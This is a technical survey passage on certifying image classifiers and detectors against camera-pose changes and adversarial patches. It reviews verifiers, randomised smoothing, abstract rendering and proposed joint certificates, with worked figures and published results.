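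The rows in metres are harder to interpret than the rows for roll, pitch and yaw, which don't depend on the shape of the scene. Durand and colleagues say the results for sideways movement are good because the movement shears the image. That is true of a ground plane seen by a level camera, but a traffic sign that faces the camera would shift instead. In their ground-plane formulas, only the ratio of the movement to the camera's height above the plane matters, so "one metre" means little for a handwritten digit.

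Certified accuracy falls quickly as the range of angles grows. On MNIST, Durand and colleagues verified 76% of the images for yaw from 0 to 1 degree, 57% for up to 3 degrees, 25% for up to 5 and none for up to 10. The critical angle of 72 degrees implies a focal length of about one and a half image widths, so a 10-degree turn moves the middle of the picture by more than a quarter of the image width. They also covered each range with one set of bounds, and splitting the range, as in the rotation tests, would probably raise the figures for the wider ranges.

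Turning the camera also brings scenery into the frame that the original photograph doesn't contain. The program has to fill the gap, usually with black. On CIFAR-10, with yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, 34% of the images passed with black filling and 42% when the program mirrored or extended the picture's edge instead. A system that crops its input from a larger frame could fill the gap with real pixels.

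The most practical test used a network that helps a pilot determine whether the runway is visible during a landing approach. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of its test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 cm in less than 2 milliseconds, so even the 16% result covers only a very small part of an approach. The network had not been trained for robustness, and they see the result as a reason to develop such training.

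### Flat scenes and warped photographs

When the camera changes position, the method assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of it. This assumption can fail badly for a sign in a street. If the example camera moves 10 cm to the side, a sign 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels in the image, and a building 50 m away shifts by 2.4. A homography that is right for the sign therefore puts the building almost 10 pixels from its true place. It also cannot show the strip of wall that the sign hid before the camera moved.

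The assumption does less harm if the network's input is only a tight crop of the sign. Pure camera rotation doesn't require the assumption, because its homography doesn't depend on the surface.

Even for a flat sign, a warped photograph differs from the one the camera would take from the new position. The 0.5 m panel from the earlier example spans 60 pixels at 10 m and 120 at 5 m. Enlarging the 10 m photograph gives a blurred version of the 5 m one, without the fine printed detail that the nearer camera would record. A certificate from one photograph covers its warped versions, and how useful it is for real views depends on how closely the warped versions match them. The difference may be negligible if the camera moves a few centimetres, but for a long approach the defender would need several starting photographs.

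### Training networks for geometric certificates

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) builds the proof into the training. Training needs a new proof for every image at every step, so the verifier has to be very fast. This one returns to plain intervals and makes up for their looseness by using extremely narrow pieces. It is fast because the paths and interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image but not on its content, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for a whole batch of images.

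At each step the training draws a random transformation $\theta$, such as a rotation angle, and a small interval around it. It then adjusts the network $f$ to reduce

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}),y\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the correct label $y$ scores well. The first term uses the image $x$ transformed by $\theta$. The second term uses $\hat f$, which combines the correct label's lowest possible score over the interval of half-width $\nu$ with the highest possible scores of the other labels over the same interval. The weight $\lambda$ balances ordinary accuracy against provable robustness.

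Cohen and colleagues tested networks trained in this way. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the fast verifier certified 63.2% against rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 80.5%. The verifier divided the rotation range into pieces of 0.0002 degrees and completed the resulting 100,000 proofs per image in about a second. On a network without this training, it never certified more than 23%, however narrow the pieces were.

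Super-DeepG certified 65% on a sample of 100 images, using the same network without the special training. The training therefore makes a network easier for a fast but coarse verifier to certify, but its benefit is less clear with a more precise verifier. On Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, the specially trained network classified only 26% of the images correctly, and both verifiers certified about 13% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

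### Voting over randomly transformed copies

Deterministic bounds still work mainly on small networks, because the verifier has to propagate them through every layer. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. For a geometric certificate, the defended model transforms many copies of the image, each by a random amount, classifies them and returns the most frequent label.

The proof uses the fact that transforming the input only moves the distribution of random transformations. Suppose the angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma=30$ degrees. If someone rotates the input by 10 degrees, the copies follow the same bell curve centred on 10 instead of 0. The two curves overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each label cannot change much. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, give the exact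 limit. If the leading label gets a share of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for all rotations up to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The shares are averages over all possible angles, and the defender can only estimate them from a sample. If 200 random copies all get the same label, the true share is at least 97.7%, at a confidence level of 99%. The formula then gives a radius of 60 degrees. The sample may still be misleading and the certificate wrong, with a chance of up to 1%. More copies reduce this chance, but it never reaches zero. Yang and colleagues consider that inadequate for safety-critical uses such as driving. They also object that the vehicle has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for every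 picture.

### Why interpolation breaks the simple proof

The argument about the moving bell curve assumes that rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same result as rotating it by 15. This is false for pixel images, because each rotation interpolates and so blurs the image a little. The same happens when a row of three pixels with the values 0, 1, 0 is shifted. A shift by half a pixel averages neighbours and gives 0.5 and 0.5. Shifting back gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of the original row.

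Fischer and colleagues repair the proof with a second layer of smoothing. They first bound the difference between an image transformed twice and the same image transformed once:

$$\big\|\,T_\beta(T_\gamma(x))-T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\,\big\|\;\le\;E.$$

Here $T$ is the transformation including interpolation, $\gamma$ is the attacker's angle and $\beta$ is the defender's random angle. Adding noise to the pixels of each rotated copy and voting over the noisy versions makes the classifier robust to any pixel change of total length $E$. The classifier then gives both images the same label, and the argument about the bell curve works again.

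Certification takes a lot of computation because each rotated copy of an image needs its own set of noisy versions. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues used up to 200 rotated copies with 15,000 noisy versions of each, or up to three million runs of the network per image. Certification took almost six minutes per image. They certified 25% of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using a network that classified 56% correctly without smoothing. On MNIST they certified 85%.

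On a version of ImageNet with 10 classes, they report 50% for the same range of angles, but the argument for this figure is weaker than for the others. Bounding $E$ over all possible angles $\gamma$ took too long for large images, so they tried ten random angles and used the largest difference. They acknowledge that the certificate therefore formally holds only against random rotations. An attacker who chose the angle might find one with a larger interpolation error.

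Interpolation also matters when the system has only the received image. For patches, the relation between the received image and the reference image is symmetric, so a certificate for one can cover the other. But a rotated image cannot be rotated back exactly, so proving that its label is stable under further rotation doesn't prove that the original had the same label. The most thorough version of Fischer and colleagues' method computes an interval for every pixel that contains all the original values compatible with the received image, then bounds $E$ over all the originals these intervals allow. A version that needs less computation uses one value of $E$ that holds for about 99% of images. On 100 MNIST images rotated adversarially by up to 30 degrees, this version gave 91 the correct label and a certificate that the original had the same one.

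Other smoothing methods cover more transformations. DeformRS moves pixels at random instead of changing their values, and *3DeformRS* (2022) applies the same idea to sets of points in space. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) covers transformations that are "resolvable", meaning that any two applied in a row can be replaced by a single one. It certifies 69% of ImageNet images for brightness changes of up to 0.4, on a scale where white is 1, and 49% for shifts of up to 56 pixels. Rotation with interpolation is not resolvable, as the half-pixel example suggests, and neither is a change of perspective.

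The newest work, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026), draws random changes along the directions in which natural images vary instead of equally in all directions. For a network that labels every pixel of a face, this raised certified pixel accuracy from 27% to 84% at the same noise setting. The two percentages cover different kinds of change, and neither applies to a range of camera positions.

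### Scenes with depth

To predict what a camera sees from a new position, a program needs the distance to each object. Hu and colleagues built a smoothing method for camera movement that uses these distances in 2022, and in 2024 published a version that adds the random noise to the pixels instead of to the camera's pose. Durand and colleagues point out that Hu and colleagues' approach needs a point cloud of the scene, which is a set of measured points in space. With a point cloud, the near sign and the far building from the earlier example each move by the right amount. A vehicle with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, can record a point cloud. A vehicle with only a camera cannot measure one directly, and a point cloud has gaps wherever one object hides another.

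*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. Its views come from CARLA, a driving simulator, so perspective and hidden surfaces are correct for the simulated scene. In the tests, the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way or moves between 10 and 15 m from the camera. The simulator renders the scene on a fine grid, for example every 0.1 degrees. At each grid point, the method adds noise to the image and the lidar points 1,000 times and records the detector's confidence that there is a car.

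The defended detector reports the median of these confidence values. Let $M_x$ be the largest distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid point, $M_p$ the same for the lidar points, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ the strengths of the two kinds of noise. Then the median at every angle in the range is at least as high as the lowest value, over all the grid points, of the percentile

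$$\underline{q}=\Phi(-s),\qquad s=\sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2+(M_p/\sigma_p)^2}.$$

For example, if $M_x/\sigma_x=0.3$ and $M_p/\sigma_p=0.4$, then $s$ is 0.5 and $\underline{q}$ is 31%. If the 31st percentile is above 0.8 at every grid point, the median is above 0.8 at every angle in between.

The table gives certified results for the widest ranges. "Reported" means that the confidence is always above 0.8. "Well placed" means that the overlap between the predicted and true three-dimensional boxes, divided by their combined volume, is always above one half.

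| Detector | Sensors | Turn ±30°: reported (%) | Turn ±30°: well placed (%) | 10–15 m: reported (%) | 10–15 m: well placed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only CLOCs has both kinds of certificate. FocalsConv provably reports the turning car in every scenario, but has no guarantee about the car's location. A second sensor therefore helps only if the detector combines the two sensors' data suitably.

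The results come from 62 simulated scenarios for each kind of movement, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. They hold with 95% confidence if, within each small step of the grid, the image differs most at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it, and an object that appears only briefly between two grid points could violate it.

Abstract rendering avoids the grid. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on every image that a camera could take of a reconstructed scene from a continuous range of poses. The scene is a Gaussian splat, a collection of up to several hundred thousand soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs that software has fitted to photographs. To draw a pixel, a renderer finds each blob's opacity $a_i$ at that pixel, its colour $c_i$ and its depth $d_i$, and adds up

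$$\sum_i a_i\,c_i\prod_{j:\;d_j<d_i}(1-a_j),$$

so that the blobs in front dim the ones behind them.

Li and colleagues replace the single camera pose with a range of poses and carry linear bounds through each step of this calculation. Ordinary renderers sort the blobs by depth, but a small movement can bring one blob in front of another. When the order is uncertain, the same blob may occupy several places in the sorted list, and the bounds include it more than once. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, which gives the same picture without sorting. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling poses was 0.574.

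In full scenes the bounds are much looser. Li and colleagues measure the distance between the lower and upper colour bounds of each pixel, where 1.73 is the distance from black to white. For a toy bulldozer in an 80 by 80 pixel image, with camera movement of up to 10 cm along each axis, the average distance was 0.85, compared with 0.31 among sampled views. The computation took 45 minutes with the range of movement divided into 20 parts. For a garden scene and a small sideways movement, the average distance was 1.10, compared with 0.08 among sampled views. Dividing the range into more parts tightens the bounds slowly. In one scene, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the average distance from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

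These experiments measure how tight the image bounds are, not whether a network's answer stays the same, and a verifier would probably certify very little with bounds this wide. The method improves on homographies by handling depth, hidden surfaces, and changes of both position and direction. However, its guarantee applies to the reconstruction, so it doesn't cover objects that were absent when the photographs were taken.

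## Combining patch certificates with geometric certificates

A patch certificate covers every pattern in one view, while a geometric certificate covers a range of views without a pattern. A printed pattern on an object that a moving camera passes requires both kinds of coverage at once. A joint certificate proves that the answer is correct for every combination of pose within a range and patch content.

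Write $\kappa$ for the camera's pose, $B$ for the pose range, $x_\kappa$ for the reference image at pose $\kappa$, and $R_\kappa$ for the regions that the pattern's footprint may occupy at that pose. The joint claim about the defended model $F$ is

$$F(x')=y\quad\text{for every }\kappa\in B\text{ and every }x'\in\mathcal{A}_{R_\kappa}(x_\kappa).$$

With a single pose in $B$ this is a patch certificate, and with $x'=x_\kappa$ it is a geometric certificate.

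A real print has the same content in every view, but under the claim the attacker can choose new content for each pose. This difference doesn't affect whether the claim holds, because a wrong answer at any one pose breaks it, and the attacker can design the print for that pose. The difference would matter for a weaker claim, such as that no print can fool the model in ten frames in a row.

### Why two separate certificates are not enough

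Call the correct label's score minus the highest other score the margin. The answer is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose it is

$$1.0-0.7\,a-0.6\,b,$$

where $a$ runs from 0 for a blank panel to 1 for the worst pattern, and $b$ runs from 0 for no turn of the camera to 1 for a turn of 5 degrees. The worst pattern alone leaves a margin of 0.3, so the patch certificate holds. The full turn alone leaves 0.4, so the geometric certificate holds too. Together they bring the margin to −0.3 and the answer is wrong. With the worst pattern in place, the margin is used up at 2.5 degrees.

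Adding the separate reductions in margin from the pattern and the turn, then comparing the sum with the original margin, isn't a safe test either. If the margin is $1.0-1.5\,ab$, neither the pattern nor the turn reduces it alone, but together they lower it to −0.5. A pattern designed for an oblique view could behave like this.

The percentages of images certified separately also don't determine the percentage certified jointly. If a model has patch certificates for 80% of the test images and geometric certificates for 70%, at least 50% of the images have both. The share with a joint certificate could still be anything from 0 to 70%.

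### What published work covers

As of December 2026, no published certificate appears to cover both a range of camera poses and arbitrary patch content. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) measures both kinds of robustness, but separately. It presents CURE, a method that trains one network to resist several kinds of small pixel change. These kinds differ in how the size of the change is measured, for example by the largest change to any pixel or by the total Euclidean length.

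Their results show that training a network for certificates against one kind of change can leave it with few or none against another. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against the first kind had certificates against that kind for 36.3% of the images and against the second kind for 6.0%. A network trained against the second kind had certificates against that kind for 56.5% and against the first for 0%. The best version of CURE had certificates for 29.3% of the images against all three kinds tested. Even this "union" accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one kind of change at a time.

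Jiang and colleagues then tested the networks on patches and geometric changes, which they had not trained for. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The last column combines small changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness.

| Training | 2 by 2 patch | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2° with shear ±2% | Four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change only | 0.0 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
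| Euclidean length only | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| CURE-Max | 0.1 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 |
| CURE-Random | 16.0 | 35.1 | 40.9 | 26.2 |
| CURE-Scratch | 10.1 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 |

No column combines a patch with a geometric change. The columns also describe different networks, because the patch results come from networks trained against smaller pixel changes than the networks used for the other results. The paper's summary measure, "generalized certified robustness", averages over the types of change. In an average over rotation and patches, an image with a certificate only for rotation counts as half a success, so the average could be 50% even if no image has both certificates.

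Other work combines changes that affect the whole frame. Korzh and colleagues, for example, certify contrast changes together with shifts. The constructions below follow from published results, but nobody appears to have carried any of them out.

### Masking at every pose

PatchCleanser's theorem requires a covering mask set and a correct label under every pair of masks. It doesn't depend on where the image came from, so it can be applied at every pose.

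Let $N(z)$ be the label that the undefended network gives to image $z$, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the mask set. Assume two things:

1. At every pose $\kappa$ in $B$, each region in $R_\kappa$ lies completely inside some mask in $\mathcal{M}$.
2. A geometric verifier has proved that $N(x_\kappa\odot\mu_1\odot\mu_2)=y$ for every $\kappa$ in $B$ and every pair of masks $\mu_1,\mu_2$ in $\mathcal{M}$, including each mask paired with itself.

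Then PatchCleanser satisfies the joint claim. Let $\kappa$ be any pose in $B$. By the two assumptions, $\mathcal{M}$ is a covering mask set for $R_\kappa$ and the reference image $x_\kappa$ passes the two-mask check. PatchCleanser's theorem therefore gives the label $y$ for every image in $\mathcal{A}_{R_\kappa}(x_\kappa)$. Since $\kappa$ was arbitrary, the claim holds for every pose in $B$.

A different mask may hide the pattern in each pose, so no single mask has to cover its footprints in all poses. For example, a square sticker 28 pixels wide might be 80 pixels to the side of the centre of a 224 by 224 image. If the camera rolls by up to 5 degrees either way, the sticker moves vertically by at most 7 pixels, but at any one angle its footprint touches at most 32 rows and 32 columns. At each angle, at least one of the standard 36 masks for 32-pixel patches therefore hides it.

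The masks stay fixed in the image while the scene moves behind them, so a program can bound each pixel's value over the pose range once and reuse the bounds for all the masked images, replacing the hidden pixels with a constant. However, the verifier must repeat the network proof for each masked image. With 36 masks there are 36 images with one mask and $36\times35/2=630$ with two different masks, or 666 in all. If the verifier cuts the pose range into 10 pieces, it needs 6,660 proofs.

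The next table lists published times for unmasked images, multiplied by 666. This calculation assumes a masked image takes as long as an unmasked one, and it leaves out the time Durand and colleagues need to bound the pixels, about half an hour on CIFAR-10.

| Verifier and test | Unmasked image | 666 masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Fast interval verifier, CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1 second | 11 minutes |
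| Super-DeepG, CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 8 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Durand and colleagues, CIFAR-10, camera movement | 41 seconds | 7.6 hours |
| Durand and colleagues, traffic signs, camera movement | 89 minutes | 41 days |

A defender can certify images in advance and stop at the first failed proof, so the times in the first three rows are practical. Once deployed, the defence needs no proofs and runs as fast as ordinary PatchCleanser.

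The larger obstacle is that all 666 proofs must succeed. Even without masks, Durand and colleagues certified few CIFAR-10 images for yaw and no traffic signs. The interval verifier did far better on rotations with a network trained for them, but that network was not trained to handle masks. A defender would have to train for both, and the results for CURE suggest that training against one kind of change can weaken a network against another. Network size is also a limit, because PatchCleanser's high accuracy on ImageNet depends on large vision transformers, which current geometric verifiers cannot handle.

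CertMask, the single-round defence of Lyu and colleagues, would not reduce the computation in the standard setting even if someone proved its voting rule sound, because its 1,176 masks outnumber the 666 combinations.

Voting over vertical bands could be cheaper. In the defence of Levine and Feizi with 19-column bands, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of the 224 bands. Suppose each band casts one vote, and a geometric verifier proves that $v$ of the bands vote for the correct label at every pose. The attacker can change at most 50 of these votes, so the correct label is sure to win if

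$$v-50>224-(v-50),$$

which means $v\ge163$. The verifier attempts 224 proofs instead of 666, and up to 61 of them may fail. Each proof should also be easier, because only 19 columns of the image are visible and uncertain. The price is lower ordinary accuracy, since a network that sees a narrow band of the object makes more mistakes.

The argument works for object detectors with ObjectSeeker. For every pose and every allowed region, one of ObjectSeeker's 120 masked images must hide the region and still let the detector produce a box that covers enough of the object. The verifier then has to bound box coordinates as well as compare scores, and the detectors in the verification competitions are still very small.

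### One verifier for the pattern and the pose

A defender can also hand both kinds of uncertainty to a single verifier. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* points out that DeepPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through a network, accepts patches directly, because "any value from 0 to 1" is already a simple bound on a pixel. For geometric changes, DeepG computes the bounds and passes them to DeepPoly. One set of input bounds can therefore contain both:

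1. Cut the pose range into narrow slices.
2. For each slice, find the union of the pattern's footprints and let every pixel in it take any value from 0 to 1.
3. Give every other pixel its geometric bounds for that slice.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the correct label has the highest score for all inputs within these bounds.

The photograph lies within the bounds for any pose in the slice and any pattern, because the pattern can change only the free pixels. If the proof succeeds for every slice, the joint claim holds. In the example with the margin of 1.0, this method would correctly fail, because the verifier would account for the worst pattern and the full turn together.

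The slices must be narrow because this method, unlike masking, frees the whole union at once. For the 0.5 m panel 5 m away and camera turns of up to 10 degrees either way, using 200 slices of 0.1 degrees keeps the free region at most 127 pixels wide, instead of 548. The defender then needs 200 proofs if they know where on the object the panel hangs.

If the pattern can be anywhere, the defender has to repeat the proofs for each position, and a 32-pixel patch has 37,249 positions in a 224 by 224 image. Using PatchCleanser's 36 masks reduces this to 36 proofs per slice, because each 32-pixel patch lies inside one of the 64-pixel squares and the defender can free one square at a time. However, this frees 8.2% of the image instead of 2%, which makes each proof much harder.

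Free pixels are hard for any verifier because the network's answer must stay the same whatever values they take. Masking avoids this by replacing them with a known constant. Jiang and colleagues used the interval method of Chiang and colleagues for patches and the fast interval verifier for geometric changes, so the bounds could be merged almost directly. But their best CIFAR-10 network had certificates for only 16% of the images against a 2 by 2 patch, which covers 0.4% of the image. For a given network and method, adding camera movement can only lower the certified share.

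Several newer tools solve parts of the problem. *OccRob* (2023) adds layers in front of a network to paint a rectangle onto the image. The rectangle's position and colour become inputs to the enlarged network, so a standard verifier can vary them. This removes the need to list positions. However, the rectangle has a single colour, and a printed pattern needs a free value for every pixel.

Nakagawa and colleagues also make the position a variable and look for the worst change to any one of their fixed groups of four pixels. Solving this problem exactly is slow, so instead of letting only one group change by at most $\varepsilon$, they limit the sum of the changes over all groups to $\varepsilon$. On the largest network in their speed tests, this cut the time from 116 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. In another test, on handwritten digits, they ruled out a change to one chosen wrong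 label for 91 of 100 images.

That network had only two hidden layers of 20 units, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1. To let four greyscale pixels change from black to white, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 2, and the relaxed limit would then also allow small changes all over the image. Camera movement is another difficulty, because a moving pattern crosses the borders of fixed groups, and even a 2 by 2 patch can overlap four groups.

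The closest tool is abstract rendering. The theorem of Li and colleagues covers a set of scenes and a set of camera poses together, so a defender could let the coloured blobs of a panel take any colour while the camera moves. Their experiments varied one thing at a time. With the camera fixed, they changed the red value of two trees by up to 0.5, and separately moved the trees by a metre and changed their opacity. Each time, the bounds contained all the sampled pictures. But camera movement alone gave very loose bounds, and free colours would loosen them further. The defender should also let each pixel of the footprint vary separately, because a print can contain finer detail than the blobs.

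### Smoothing over poses around a patch defence

Randomised smoothing does not use a network verifier. The defended system makes many randomly transformed copies of the received image, runs a patch defence such as PatchCleanser on each, and returns the most frequent label.

If the received image contains a pattern, each transformation also moves the pattern, so the region set must cover the moved pattern in each copy. Let $q$ be the probability that a random copy of the reference image has a patch certificate for the correct label and for a region set that covers the moved pattern. On every such copy, the patch defence returns the correct label whatever the pattern shows, so the correct label gets at least a fraction $q$ of the votes.

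Now let the camera roll, and let the random angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the argument of Fischer and colleagues about the moving bell curve, applied to the question "does this copy have a certificate?", the correct label keeps more than half of the votes for every roll smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

as long as $q$ is above one half. With $\sigma=10$ degrees and $q=0.9$, the joint certificate covers rolls of up to 12.8 degrees. With $q=0.6$ it covers 2.5 degrees.

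This needs only ordinary runs of the network. Checking 200 copies under all 666 combinations of masks takes 133,200 runs, which is feasible even for a large vision transformer. If all 200 copies pass, the certificate covers about 20 degrees with 99% confidence. Using the method in practice takes a lot of compute, because 200 copies with 36 masks each already require 7,200 runs per picture.

The defender must also plan for larger patches, because the random transformations can enlarge them. If a transformation enlarges the image by 30%, a 32-pixel patch can affect 43 columns after interpolation, and PatchCleanser's masks grow from 64 to 73 pixels. Copies in which the pattern outgrows the region set don't count towards $q$. Widening the bell curve therefore increases the factor $\sigma$ but tends to lower $q$.

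The formula for $r$ assumes a resolvable transformation, such as a shift by whole pixels. Most camera movements cause interpolation errors, which *TSS* (2020), another smoothing method, treats as a separate difficulty for rotation and scaling. Because of these errors, each copy that the patch defence receives differs slightly from the one in the proof, at pixels all over the image, and needs a mixed certificate instead of an ordinary one.

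Fischer and colleagues used 15,000 noisy versions per copy. At that rate, 200 copies and 666 mask combinations would require about two billion runs per image, so the construction is practical for shifts but not yet for rotation or perspective.

Smoothing does well on these transformations when there are no patches. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, *GSmooth* (2022) reports certified accuracies of 70.6% for *TSS*, 65.6% for its own method and 62.5% for DeepG. For scaling of up to 30%, which resembles driving towards a flat sign, the two smoothing methods, TSS and GSmooth, reach 58.8% and 54.3%, and DeepG certifies nothing.

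Smoothing cannot provide the 666 proofs that the masking construction needs, because it transforms an image that already has masks on it, and so moves the masks. When the real camera moves, the scene moves but the masks stay where they are, so the proofs would cover the wrong images.

### From warped photographs to real views

All three constructions give guarantees for the images $x_\kappa$, which a program usually makes by warping one photograph. The guarantees apply to a real object only if the camera's pictures of it match those images. The match can be good for a flat sign in a tight crop, but a street scene has depth, and no proof about the warped photograph covers the resulting errors.

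Another source of mismatch is that a printed patch can affect pixels outside the region it covers. Larger regions are enough to account for blur and compression, but automatic exposure changes every pixel. Masking and the single verifier have an advantage here because their proofs already work with a range of values for each pixel. Widening the range of every visible pixel by $\varepsilon$ turns the joint certificate into a mixed one without adding any proofs. In the earlier exposure example, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 5 grey levels when the panel fills 1% of the frame. However, wider ranges loosen the bounds, and CIFAR-10 networks can tolerate little loosening. Even with no patch and no camera movement, the network that Jiang and colleagues trained specifically against pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels had certificates for 36.3% of the images.

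The proof for masking does not require $x_\kappa$ to come from a flat scene. A defender with a three-dimensional model of the street could replace the warped photographs with the bounds from abstract rendering and keep the rest of the argument, but all 666 proofs would then have to succeed with those much looser bounds.
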